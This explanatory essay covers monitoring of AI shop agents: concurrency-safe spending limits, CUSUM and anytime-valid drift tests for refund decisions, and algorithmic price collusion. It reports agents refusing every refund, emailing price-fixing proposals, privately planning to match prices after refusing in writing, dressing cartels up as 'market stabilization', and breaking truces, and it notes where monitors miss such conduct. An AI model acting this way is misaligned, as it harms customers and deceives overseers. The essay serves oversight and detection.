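Peng first tested whether MasuGate prevented overspending when 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. With no coordination between the check and the payment, an average of 79.4 transfers went through. A version that used Cedar, an existing policy engine, let through 80.8, because it received the total as part of the request and the payment came afterwards. MasuGate, a global lock and a hand-written transaction each allowed exactly 50, which suggests that coordinating the check with the payment matters more than the choice of product.

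Whether MasuGate was faster than a global lock depended on how long each protected action took. When the action took almost no time, MasuGate completed 88.9 transfers a second and was about 13% slower than the global lock. When each action took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86.4 a second and the global lock only 52.7. But 52.7 a second is over 4.5 million a day, so a small shop could safely use the global lock, which is simpler, provided it didn't hold the lock while waiting for a person.

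In another test, one transfer waited for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competing transfer arrived. A global lock kept during the wait protected the approval but delayed all 16 unrelated transfers. Rechecking let the 16 proceed, but the competing transfer used the money and the approved one failed. Holding and reserving both protected the approval and let all 16 through.

Approval took one second in these tests, but a real owner might take hours, and holds would then cause much longer delays. With 64 teams and many pending approvals, reserving let only 12.4% of unrelated transfers finish during the one-second wait, compared with 7.5% for holding. Peng attributes this partly to queueing in the prototype.

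The most realistic test simulated 256 purchasing jobs that shared daily cost limits, team budgets and stock. It followed a script and used no language model. The comparison included Omnigent and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, two tools for governing agents. These are averages over five runs:

| System | Jobs completed | Completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
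| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate, rechecking | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| MasuGate, reserving | 70.6 | 70.6 |

The toolkit's result is the most useful for an owner who wants a simple total. Its built-in cost counter checks the limit and adds the charge in a single step, and no agent exceeded its daily cost limit in any run. But the toolkit checked purchases against team budgets and stock limits before the database recorded them, and one team and one item exceeded their limits in every run. Such a counter can therefore protect its own total without protecting the others.

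Peng designed the workload to produce conflicts by directing half the activity at popular teams and items, so the gap would probably be smaller in a quiet business. The tests also don't include a payment company or an agent that makes unexpected requests.

MasuGate also lets managers change rules without touching the payment code. To make five changes, such as adding a new limit for each agent or replacing a 24-hour window with a seven-day one, Peng edited 18 lines of rules and four lines of trusted code. The same changes to the hand-written version required editing 22 lines of trusted code. Line counts are a rough measure of effort, but being able to change rules this way seems an advantage for an owner who is still working out which limits make sense.

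### Splitting payments to avoid a total

People have long tried to stay under limits on totals. US banks must add up a customer's cash transactions over a business day when deciding whether to report them, so someone could try to spread the money across several days or banks. *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324*, a guide from the Federal Criminal Attorneys law firm, gives an example of each. In one, a man uses three banks and none of them recognizes a reportable transaction, which defeats a total that covers only one bank. In the other, a customer pays $12,000 for building work in three cash payments of $4,000 over three days, which would defeat a total that covers only one day.

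Whether this is a crime depends on the person's purpose. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports, or to attempt or help with this. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. It rises to ten if the person breaks another US law at the same time, or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The maximum sentence can therefore depend on a longer running total.

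A test based on purpose is harder to apply to an AI agent, because the owner can't be sure its explanation for splitting an order is accurate. The $250 daily total includes every order, whatever the reason for it. The owner needs to know the reason only when deciding whether to let the agent, or a customer who keeps opening new accounts, keep access.

### The missing count at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. An important cause was that Knight had moved a running total to the wrong place, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

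Knight's software could split a customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the market. An older part of the program counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that part in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program without testing whether the old code still worked.

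In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August, a setting meant for the new software activated the old code on that server. Without the count, the server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. Another part of Knight's system detected that the requests were complete, but that information never reached the program sending the orders. The 212 customer requests led to 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per request.

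Every order sent after the customer's request was complete was a mistake, so this resembles the chair-buying loop more than a set of individually acceptable actions. But a check on one order would have had trouble finding the mistake, because the difference between a proper order and a mistaken one was the number of shares already traded. Knight limited the price of each order, but the limit didn't apply to these orders, and even if it had, it wouldn't have stopped those close to the market price.

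A second total could have limited the loss. The unexpected trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The staff had to find the fault while the orders continued, and in one attempt to fix it they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there too.

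Knight's positions also show why it matters how a total is calculated. The firm ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own. The sum of the two, $6.65 billion, is a much better indication of how much Knight had to unwind than the difference, which is only $350 million.

The rule that Knight broke (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed credit or capital limits "in the aggregate", both for each customer and for the broker itself. The rule also covers mistaken orders, including duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size. Brokers therefore need both kinds of check, and the check on the total must be able to stop an order before it reaches the market. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle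 the agency's first case under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule* includes a finding that some brokers rely too much on several separate controls and fail to consider them together.

### Harms that a total can miss

A total requires a common unit, and some harms don't have one. The owner can add a $10 refund to a $10 discount, but $10 of store credit may cost the shop less, because some customers never use it and the others spend it on goods the shop sells at a profit. Adding a week's delay for one customer to an unfair refusal for another is harder still. The owner could assign a dollar value to each, but the total would depend mostly on the values chosen.

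For some of these harms, the software can store facts instead of a number. OpenAgentFlow, which Chen and colleagues tested, records private information that agents have read and looks for it in later messages. It could recognize a phone number from a contact list in an outgoing email, even if a different agent wrote the email. In 300 test cases, it made the right decision 94% of the time and blocked about 95% of attacks. This works for leaks because the same information appears in both the source and the later message, but there is no similar item to search for when an agent treats customers unfairly.

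Per-customer totals also depend on identifying customers correctly. If the shop allows each customer $100 in refunds a month, someone with three email addresses could collect $270 by claiming a $90 refund from each. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that their detector has this problem, and that keeping a longer history won't fix a total that combines the wrong records. Matching customers by delivery address would catch some of these cases, but it would also combine the claims of flatmates who order separately. The shop's overall limit doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show which customer is responsible.

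Software can also check a limit in the wrong place. Knight's software had a function to count shares, but at a point where it no longer controlled the orders. In the shop, the refund total will be wrong if the software updates it when a claim arrives and a later step adds return postage. The safest place to check the limit is immediately before the money moves, using the final amount.

Even the best limit on payments wouldn't catch an agent that refuses every refund, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the vending test. Requiring a minimum amount of refunds wouldn't solve this, because on some days no customer has a valid claim.

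## Detecting a change in how refunds are decided

Wrongful refusals add nothing to the day's refund total, so a spending limit can't detect them. The owner has to track the share of claims the agent approves and compare it with a baseline.

Suppose the shop's employees approved 70% of refund claims before the agent took over, which came to about five refunds a day. The shop then gets about seven claims a day, or 49 a week, and an agent that decides as the employees did should approve about 34 of them. But chance alone would bring the number down to 28 or fewer about twice a year. If the owner investigates every such week, they will sometimes find nothing, but if they wait for a worse week, they may miss a smaller, lasting change.

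Each weekly count ignores the weeks before it. Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean describe the same weakness in some control charts, which factories use to spot faults in production. A chart that judges only the latest observation works well for a large, sudden shift, but it ignores recent history, which contains most of the evidence of a small, lasting shift.

### The cumulative sum test

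The British statistician E. S. Page published a test in 1954 that keeps this evidence. The *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, requires two rates: the baseline, here 70% approval, and a worse rate that the owner wants to detect, here 50%. Each decision then changes a score according to how much likelier that decision is at the worse rate than at the baseline:

```
refusal:    ln(0.50 / 0.30) = +0.51
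approval:   ln(0.50 / 0.70) = -0.34
```

Refusals make up 30% of decisions at the baseline and 50% at the worse rate, so each refusal is some evidence of a change, and each approval is somewhat weaker evidence against one. Taking the logarithm lets the software add the evidence up. If *x*ₙ is the value for decision *n*, the score after that decision is

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ)

The score starts at zero and never falls below it. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, which in this example is ln(1000), or 6.91. This is how the score might move over eight claims:

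| Claim | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | 0.51 |
| 2 | Refuse | 1.02 |
| 3 | Approve | 0.69 |
| 4 | Refuse | 1.20 |
| 5 | Approve | 0.86 |
| 6 | Approve | 0.52 |
| 7 | Approve | 0.19 |
| 8 | Approve | 0 |

The software only has to store the current score. Starting from a score of zero, 14 refusals in a row trigger an alarm, so the test would have caught Claude Opus 4.7, which refused every refund, at the 14th refusal. It would have caught Opus 5's unanswered emails only if the software counted a claim as refused after a set time without a reply, such as three days.

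Page's test builds on one that Abraham Wald developed a few years earlier for choosing between two hypotheses. Wald's test adds up the same values but has two boundaries. If the sum reaches the upper one, the tester accepts the worse rate, and if it reaches the lower one, the tester accepts the baseline and stops. An owner can't stop monitoring then, because an agent that behaves well in March may change in April. Page's test in effect starts a new Wald test each time the score returns to zero.

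Without this reset, 300 decisions at the baseline rate would bring the sum down to about −25. If the agent then began approving only 50% of claims, the sum would need around 280 more decisions just to get back to zero. A long good record would therefore delay the detection of an agent that had since gone wrong.

### How long detection takes

The *detection delay* is the number of decisions between the start of a harmful change and the alarm. It is roughly the threshold divided by the average change in the score per decision. At 50% approval, the average change is half of +0.51 plus half of −0.34, or about +0.087, so a threshold of 6.91 gives a delay of about 79 decisions. The last column below assumes that the mix of claims hasn't changed, so every refusal beyond the usual 30% is a mistake.

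| Approval rate after the change | Average change in score | Decisions before the alarm | Extra refusals by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.426 | 16 | 10 |
| 50% | +0.087 | 79 | 16 |
| 65% | −0.040 | No steady climb | – |

At seven claims a day, the owner would learn of the fall to 10% in two or three days and of the fall to 50% in 11 days.

If approvals fall only to 65%, the score goes down on average and keeps returning to zero. The test can then raise an alarm only after an unusual run of refusals, which takes about 1,500 decisions, or seven months, by a standard approximation. The owner could add a second test tuned to 65%. In that test, each refusal adds only 0.154 and each approval subtracts 0.074, so the score rises by an average of 0.0058 per decision and detection takes about 1,200 decisions.

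The improvement is larger than it looks, because at the same threshold the second test also raises far fewer false alarms than the first. If the owner lowers the second test's threshold to about 4.6, the two tests raise false alarms about equally often, and the second detects the fall to 65% in roughly 800 decisions. That still takes nearly four months, during which about 40 customers wrongly go without a refund. At $50 each they lose $2,000, so this smaller change costs customers more before anybody notices it than the fall to 10%, which costs them about $500.

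The same method can detect an agent that has become too generous. A test tuned to a rise from 70% to 90% would take about 59 decisions to detect it. The owner probably needs tests for both rises and falls, since the vending agents erred in both directions.

### How often the alarm is false

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* that a threshold of ln(1000) gives an average run of at least 1,000 decisions before a false alarm. They warn that this bound may be very conservative for the cumulative sum test. It is very conservative for the shop, where the same approximation as before gives an average run of about 19,000 decisions, or more than seven years.

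An owner who can check a false alarm in ten minutes would do better with a lower threshold. At 4.0, the test would raise a false alarm about every 1,000 decisions, or every five months, and would detect the fall to 50% after about 46 decisions instead of 79. These are averages, so the first false alarm could easily come in the first month.

Shin and colleagues cite proofs that if the owner knew both rates exactly, no other test with the same average run to a false alarm would have a shorter worst-case average delay than this one.

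### Checking after every decision

Many firms use a simpler method. They compare the average over a recent window with the baseline and raise an alarm when the difference is *statistically significant*, meaning that a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable for a single comparison, but repeating it after every decision makes a false alarm much more likely.

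Firms often use one language model to score another's work. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured the effect of repeated comparison when trying to detect a change in the scoring model. The repeated comparison raised a false alarm in 75% of the 60 simulated runs where nothing changed. In runs where something did change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this problem. One way to understand them is as a bet against the baseline. Start with $1, multiply it by 5/3 after each refusal and by 5/7 after each approval. If the agent really approves 70% of claims, the average multiplier is

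0.3 × 5/3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

so the bet is fair. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the $1 ever growing to $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however often somebody looks. The guarantee also holds if the approval rate moves around, as long as the chance of approval never drops below 70%. The owner therefore doesn't have to know the exact rate on every day, only a rate that a good agent would stay above.

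These multipliers are the cumulative sum values before taking logarithms, but Page's test resets the stake to $1 whenever it falls below that. This lets the test react quickly to a late change, but the repeated top-ups mean it will eventually raise a false alarm. Shin and colleagues show that a test can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by dividing one stake among all the possible starting dates of a change. The later the change comes, the longer such a test takes to detect it. For a shop that expects to run its agent for years, occasional false alarms seem preferable to that growing delay.

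Li compared a betting test with a version of Page's test called Page–Hinkley. Both kept false alarms within the 10% allowed. When a new version of the scoring model gave slightly higher marks, the betting test raised an alarm in 97% of runs and Page–Hinkley in 8%. On a second set of data, the figures were 83% and 40%. The performance of Page's test depends heavily on the size of change the user tunes it to find, so these results are weaker evidence against it than they appear.

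### When the size or place of the change is unknown

An owner rarely knows in advance whether an agent will drift to 65% or 10%. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes running several tests, each tuned to a different change, and averaging their evidence. Each test needs only a fixed amount of memory. The shop could run three, tuned to 65%, 50% and 10%, and raise an alarm when the average of their exponentiated scores reaches 1,000. In the worst case, two of the scores add almost nothing to the average, so the third has to reach 3,000. That raises the threshold on its log score by ln(3), or about 1.1, so detecting a fall to 50% takes about 13 more decisions.

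It is also unclear where the change will occur. Suppose the shop sells ten kinds of product, each with a tenth of the claims, and the agent starts approving only 10% of claims for glassware. The overall approval rate falls from 70% to 64%, and the test tuned to 50% will mostly stay near zero.

Ten separate tests would do much better. To keep the same guarantee for all of them together, the owner would raise each threshold to ln(10,000), or 9.21. The glassware test would then detect the change after about 22 glassware claims, which arrive in about a month. Li found the same pattern in experiments where quality dropped for only one topic. Separate monitors detected a mild drop, but a monitor that pooled all the topics never did, however much of the budget Li spent on scoring.

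### Comparing two groups of customers

Testing each group of customers separately can also reveal that the agent has started treating one group worse. But if the agent has treated the groups unequally since the first day, there is no change to detect, so the owner should compare the groups with each other instead of with the past.

Detecting a small gap in approval rates takes many claims. Suppose the agent approves 70% of claims from one group and 65% from the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, the owner needs about 1,370 claims from each group. At seven claims a day, that takes more than a year. If one group makes only a tenth of the claims, the owner needs about 7,900 in total, which takes about three years. Detecting a gap between 10% and 30% refusals takes only about 60 claims from each group.

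These figures are for a single comparison at the end. An owner who checks every week needs an anytime-valid test, such as the one Shin and colleagues describe. It compares two streams of data side by side for evidence that they differ, and needs no outside baseline. Shin and colleagues note that detecting a change from unequal streams to equal ones is much harder, and they know of no powerful test for it. Confirming that a biased agent has been fixed may therefore be harder than detecting the bias.

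A gap can also disappear when the owner pools different kinds of claim. In this invented example, the agent treats the second group worse on both kinds:

| Group | Broken goods approved | Late returns approved | All claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Second | 560 of 800 (70%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

The totals match because the second group makes more claims for broken goods, which the agent approves more often.

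Pooling different types of claims can also create a gap between groups of customers. Suppose the agent approves 80% of broken-goods claims and 40% of late returns, whoever makes them. Two groups each make 1,000 claims. The first group makes 800 for broken goods and the second makes 400, and the rest are late returns. The agent then approves 72% of the first group's claims and 56% of the second's, entirely because the groups claimed for different things.

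So the owner should compare approval rates within each category of claim, although each extra division leaves fewer claims in each comparison. And if the agent decides which claims count as late returns, it might put more of the second group's borderline claims in that category. The approval rates within each category could then be equal even though the agent had treated the second group worse.

### Where the baseline comes from

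All of these tests except the comparison between groups depend on the 70%, which is easy to get wrong. If the owner estimates it from 200 past claims, chance could put it six points too high or too low. With 2,000 claims, the margin is about two points. If the employees' long-run rate was actually 60% and the agent matches it, the test tuned to 50% would raise a false alarm about every 300 decisions instead of every 19,000.

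Even an accurate baseline can go out of date. If a story about the shop's easy refunds spreads online and brings in false claims, a good agent should approve a smaller share, and the test will raise an alarm. If the shop sells a bad batch of lamps, the proper approval rate might rise to 90%, and an agent that had become much too strict could keep approving 70% without triggering an alarm.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several possible sources of change, including users' requests, the model, its tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. An alarm alone doesn't show where the change began. The paper also cites work by Helm and colleagues suggesting that fixed baselines may not suit agents that learn.

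The agent can also influence its own baseline. An owner with no records from employees might use the agent's first month as the baseline. If the agent already refused 60% of claims that month, that rate would count as normal in the test. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a version of this problem in tests of long conversations. The models' performance began to decline at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to measure. In one study, the best detector tested caught a later change in less than 7% of cases.

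The researchers then removed this background decline and tried again with detectors they had developed on GPT-4o-mini. A cumulative sum rule caught 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third. Another rule caught 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where nothing was wrong. The detectors had only 33 turns in each conversation to find the change, but an owner who replaces the model behind an agent still shouldn't assume that the old thresholds will work.

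If the agent refuses nearly everyone, customers with weak claims may stop asking for refunds. A larger share of the remaining claims would then be valid, so the proper approval rate would be higher than it was when employees decided.

### Comparing cashiers with each other

Shops had a similar problem long before AI agents, because a cashier can steal by recording a refund that no customer asked for and keeping the money. Companies in the National Retail Federation's *2023 Retail Security Survey* (2023), which covered 177 US retail brands, attributed an average of 29% of their inventory losses to employee theft. Many retailers look for such theft with *exception-based reporting*, software that searches till records for unusual behaviour. Appriss Retail's *What Kinds of Employee Fraud Does AI Catch?* (2019) cites an earlier edition of the survey in which a little more than half of retailers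 used it. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, survey participants ranked this software among their top five measures against internal theft.

The usual baseline is what other cashiers do. In StorePulse's *Loss Prevention*, a guide to one such product, a cashier with a rate at the store average scores near 0, and one with a rate two or three standard deviations above it scores near 100. The guide calls the score "a screening tool, not a verdict", because a cashier at the customer service desk handles more refunds. The DoD Office of Inspector General uses a simpler warning sign for the shops on US military bases: one or a few people process most of the refunds or cancelled sales.

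Katalystos' *Voids and refunds are 6% of restaurant fraud cases* describes a manager of three fast-food restaurants in Nebraska who put about 275 false refunds on his own cards over seven and a half months. The refunds averaged $109, too little to trigger an ordinary alert on large refunds, but totaled $30,075. Katalystos recommends ranking employees by how often they give refunds instead of by the amounts, but acknowledges that nobody has independently measured how well this works.

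The best evidence on monitoring of this kind comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), a study of 392 restaurants before and after they installed software that reported suspicious transactions by individual servers. The vendor's travel schedule determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting. Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant, and revenue rose by about 7%, or $2,975 a week.

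The software flagged only cases so blatant that a server couldn't defend them, which the researchers call the "tip of the theft iceberg". Some of the extra revenue may therefore come from a drop in theft that the software never identified. In a version published in 2015, Pierce and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from existing staff changing their behaviour, not from dishonest staff leaving.

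This result is encouraging for monitoring people, but it may not carry over to AI agents. The servers knew their managers could now see what they did, and they could earn more tips by giving better service. An agent has no wages to lose, and unless somebody tells it about the monitor, it has no reason to act differently. The owner would have to rely on the monitor to find bad decisions. The restaurant study provides little evidence of what share of the theft the software caught, because it can't measure the theft the software missed.

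*Machine Learning Applied to Point-of-Sale Fraud Detection* (2018) reports that a model trained on one restaurant's till records scored 91% or better on every measure when it looked for fraud in another restaurant. But the model needed enough known cases of fraud to learn from, and a shop that has just installed an agent has no known examples of the agent's mistakes.

Comparison with colleagues has a more basic weakness here. In a store with 20 cashiers, one who steals stands out because the cashiers mostly decide for themselves. But 20 copies of the same agent may all decide the same way, so if an update makes them all refuse too many claims, each copy will still be close to the average.

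### Old claims with known answers

An owner can avoid some of these problems by giving the agent the same claims repeatedly. Li uses this method to tell whether a score is falling because the product has become worse or because the model scoring it has become stricter. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of examples, called *anchors*. The model then scores an anchor at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the model's scores move away from the human scores, the model must have changed.

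Li's system detected the new version of the scoring model in all 60 runs, after a median of about 500 items, when it had 200 anchors and one was marked after every five new items. With 50 anchors and one marked after every 20 items, it detected the change in only four runs. On the second set of data, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the first setup and again in four with the second.

Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In a test with a harsher scoring model, the smaller set of anchors responded so slowly that the system wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs. With the larger set, the diagnosis was correct in all 60. A shop owner who has a second AI model review the agent's refusals could face the same problem, since a stricter reviewer and a worse agent could trigger the same alarm.

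The idea should also work on the refund agent. The owner could keep 200 old claims, with the evidence the employees had, and ask the agent to decide a few of them each day without paying anyone. Suppose the employees approved 140 of the 200, and the agent used to approve about as many but now approves only 100. A change in the customers can't explain the drop, because the claims are the same.

The employees' answers still have to be right. Two careful people may disagree about a broken lamp with no photograph, and for many claims nobody will ever know what happened. The owner should leave these claims out when counting errors but could keep them for detecting change, since a different answer to an old claim can reveal a change even when neither answer is certain. Li also points out that anchors lose their value if the standard behind them changes. If the shop starts requiring photographs,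 somebody will have to decide the old claims again.

The owner must also give the agent the old claims under the same conditions as the new ones. An agent that has run a shop for months may have notes that describe refunds as a waste of money. A fresh copy tested without those notes could approve all 140 valid claims while the working agent keeps refusing customers their refunds.

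## Prices and harm that arises between competing agents

Prices are harder for an owner to judge than refund decisions. The shop's own records contain the claim, the evidence and the decision, which are enough to judge most refunds. To tell whether a price is too high, the owner has to compare it with the price competition would produce, which depends partly on rivals whose records the owner doesn't have.

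### A price that passes every day

Suppose the shop and one rival sell similar vases that cost them $10 each. At a price of $20, each shop sells 20 vases a day and makes a $200 profit. Over three days, the shop's agent raises its price to $23, staying within its limit of 5% a day, and the rival's agent does the same. Each shop now sells 17 vases a day and makes a $221 profit.

A shop is normally free to charge $23 for a vase. But customers of the two shops together pay $102 a day more for 34 vases than they would have at $20, or $3,060 more over 30 days. Another six people a day would have bought a vase at $20 but go without.

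The shop's own records show little sign of this. The price stops moving after the third day, so a monitor that looks for changes detects nothing after that. Profit is up 10.5%, which most owners would take as evidence that the agent is doing well.

Good short-term results can also mislead owners about their own business's interests. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *Your AI is already setting prices*, describe a fashion platform whose AI made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. Margins rose 8% in 21 days, but three months later sales were down 40%. They argue that each such decision is defensible on its own, and that firms rarely audit the combined effect as often as the prices change. They don't name the platform or show that its prices caused the fall, so the case is an illustration rather than strong evidence.

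### Measuring the distance from competition

Economists often measure how far a market has moved from competition toward monopoly with this ratio:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a firm earns when every firm chooses the price that is best for itself, given the others' prices. Monopoly profit is what it would earn if a single owner set all the prices to maximize combined profit. A result of 0 means the firms earn the competitive profit, and 1 means they earn the monopoly profit.

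In the vase example, each shop sells 40 vases a day, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's. If both charge the same price, the results are:

| Price at both shops | Daily sales per shop | Daily profit per shop | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (competitive) | 20 | $200 | 0 |
| $22 | 18 | $216 | 0.64 |
| $23 | 17 | $221 | 0.84 |
| $25 (monopoly) | 15 | $225 | 1 |

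The shops get 84% of the possible extra profit from a price rise of only $3, so a modest increase can mean that most of the competition has gone.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

When both shops charge $25, either could make more money for a day by undercutting the other. If one shop drops to $21 while the other stays at $25, it sells 23 vases and makes $253 instead of $225. This temptation normally keeps prices down. But suppose the rival responds by charging $20 for the next two days and the first shop has to match it. The first shop then earns $50 less over those two days than it would have at $25, which is more than the $28 it gained.

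*Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) showed that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn the most over time. They set prices simultaneously in repeated rounds, and could remember recent prices but not send messages. They learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers made one program undercut its rival, the rival cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back. The researchers concluded that the programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts.

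Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt this market in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and also found high prices, but their results did not support the original explanation. They stopped the programs from learning and calculated each one's most profitable strategy against its partner's fixed strategy. A single round of undercutting, as in the original test, lost money in 92% of pairs, but the most profitable strategy gained 17.5% on average. Prices therefore stayed high because the programs never tried that strategy.

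Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired programs that had trained with different partners, and coordination fell by 80%. This suggests that replacing one of two agents might bring prices down, at least until the new pair has had time to adapt.

The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) raises a similar doubt about another experiment, in which apparent punishment seems to have been a pursuit of immediate profit. The explanation matters to anyone trying to break up the pattern, but it doesn't change the $23 that buyers pay.

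The original programs also learned slowly, over hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, even 100,000 rounds would take 274 years. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms in the same simple market sometimes learned collusive pricing far faster.

### Petrol stations and language models

Some of the best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how profit margins changed when stations adopted pricing software. Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without any. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

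If the software had simply predicted demand better, it should have helped isolated stations too. The researchers had to infer from pricing which stations had adopted the software, so they may have misclassified some. A manager who looked only at one station's records could not have found the pattern, because it depends on what the station across the road was using.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices while able to see one another's past prices. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. An owner could therefore accidentally make collusion more likely by rewriting a prompt.

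### Price proposals between vending agents

The competing agents in Vending-Bench Arena can email one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,583 of these emails, written by 13 models over 20 simulated years. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade collusion. One of the researchers works at Andon Labs, which runs the test.

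The researchers classified the emails in three stages:

1. A language model read each email and assigned it one of 12 types, such as a threat or a proposal to fix prices.
2. Software compared the factual claims in the email with the simulation's records.
3. A language model read a summary of the sender's reasoning to look for intent.

They labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, meaning the email contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or collusion. About 65% of those emails made false claims, and about 21%, or roughly 68 emails, involved collusion. That is about one in every 38 emails the agents sent. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, writing as "Charlie Downs", asked Gemini 3 Pro to consider charging $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

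An owner can recognize an explicit proposal to collude without any price data. A gate on outgoing email could stop it, so a per-action check can catch this kind of collusion, though not in every case. In a sample of 50 emails, the first stage identified only four of the seven that a researcher had marked as misaligned. An owner can also read only the emails that their own agent sends or receives, so they would miss a deal between two rivals.

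The false claims may often have been mistakes, but at least some of the collusion was deliberate. The third stage confirmed intent in none of the 131 false-claim emails it examined, but it did in 33 of the 87 other emails, and those 33 were concentrated in collusion.

In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This suggests that Fable 5 is more likely to form cartels, but if the two models were equally likely to do so, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 10% of the time. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

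Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as illegal, but it later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". A filter that searched emails for the words "price-fixing" would probably miss a proposal worded like that.

Agents also broke their agreements. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a run in which every agent was buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then charged $2.14. According to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed setting price floors or splitting up the products.

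Customers usually benefit when sellers break a truce, because the sellers start competing again. A monitor that treated broken promises as the main problem would mistake this benefit for a harm and overlook the harm to buyers while the truce holds.

### High prices without a proposal

An agent can also refuse to join a cartel and still keep its prices high. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, a second-hand summary of Andon Labs' results, describes a case in which Fable 5 refused in writing to fix prices while privately planning to match its competitors. Li and colleagues' rules would count the refusal as good behaviour. The rules also never flag an agent for matching a price on its own initiative, because that is ordinary competition. Their study therefore can't measure how often agents coordinate without words.

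To detect this kind of coordination, a monitor needs rivals' prices and an estimate of the competitive price. The shop can usually collect rivals' prices from their websites. The competitive price is much harder to estimate, because nobody charges it while the coordination lasts. The owner could use prices from before the agents arrived, or from a town with more sellers, but costs and customers may differ there.

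Small errors in the estimate can change Δ a lot. In the vase example, competitive and monopoly profit differ by only $25. If the competitive profit is really $215 instead of $200, the shop's $221 profit gives a Δ of 0.60 instead of 0.84.

The owner could also test a copy of the agent by showing it a history in which the rival has just cut its price to $21. The most profitable reply that day is $20.25, which would earn about $210. An agent that charges $12 would earn $74, so it may be giving up money to punish the rival. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that retaliation followed by a return to high prices doesn't by itself reveal why prices were high, so this test can only give the owner a reason to investigate further. The owner may also be reluctant to run the test, because the owner makes an extra $21 a day while both prices stay at $23.

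### When words and actions differ

Monitors need more than an agent's messages, even when the agent discusses a scheme openly. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had Gemma 3 12B, a small language model, play a silver trader at Deutsche Bank. The simulation used transcripts from a real lawsuit over silver price manipulation. The model repeatedly received scripted requests from UBS, another bank, to help move the price.

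In the main experiment, Margolin ran the simulation 50 times and scored the trader's response to six requests in each run. These are the totals for all 300 requests:

| What the trader wrote | Traded as UBS asked | Didn't trade as asked |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 2 | 31 |
| Didn't agree | 53 | 214 |

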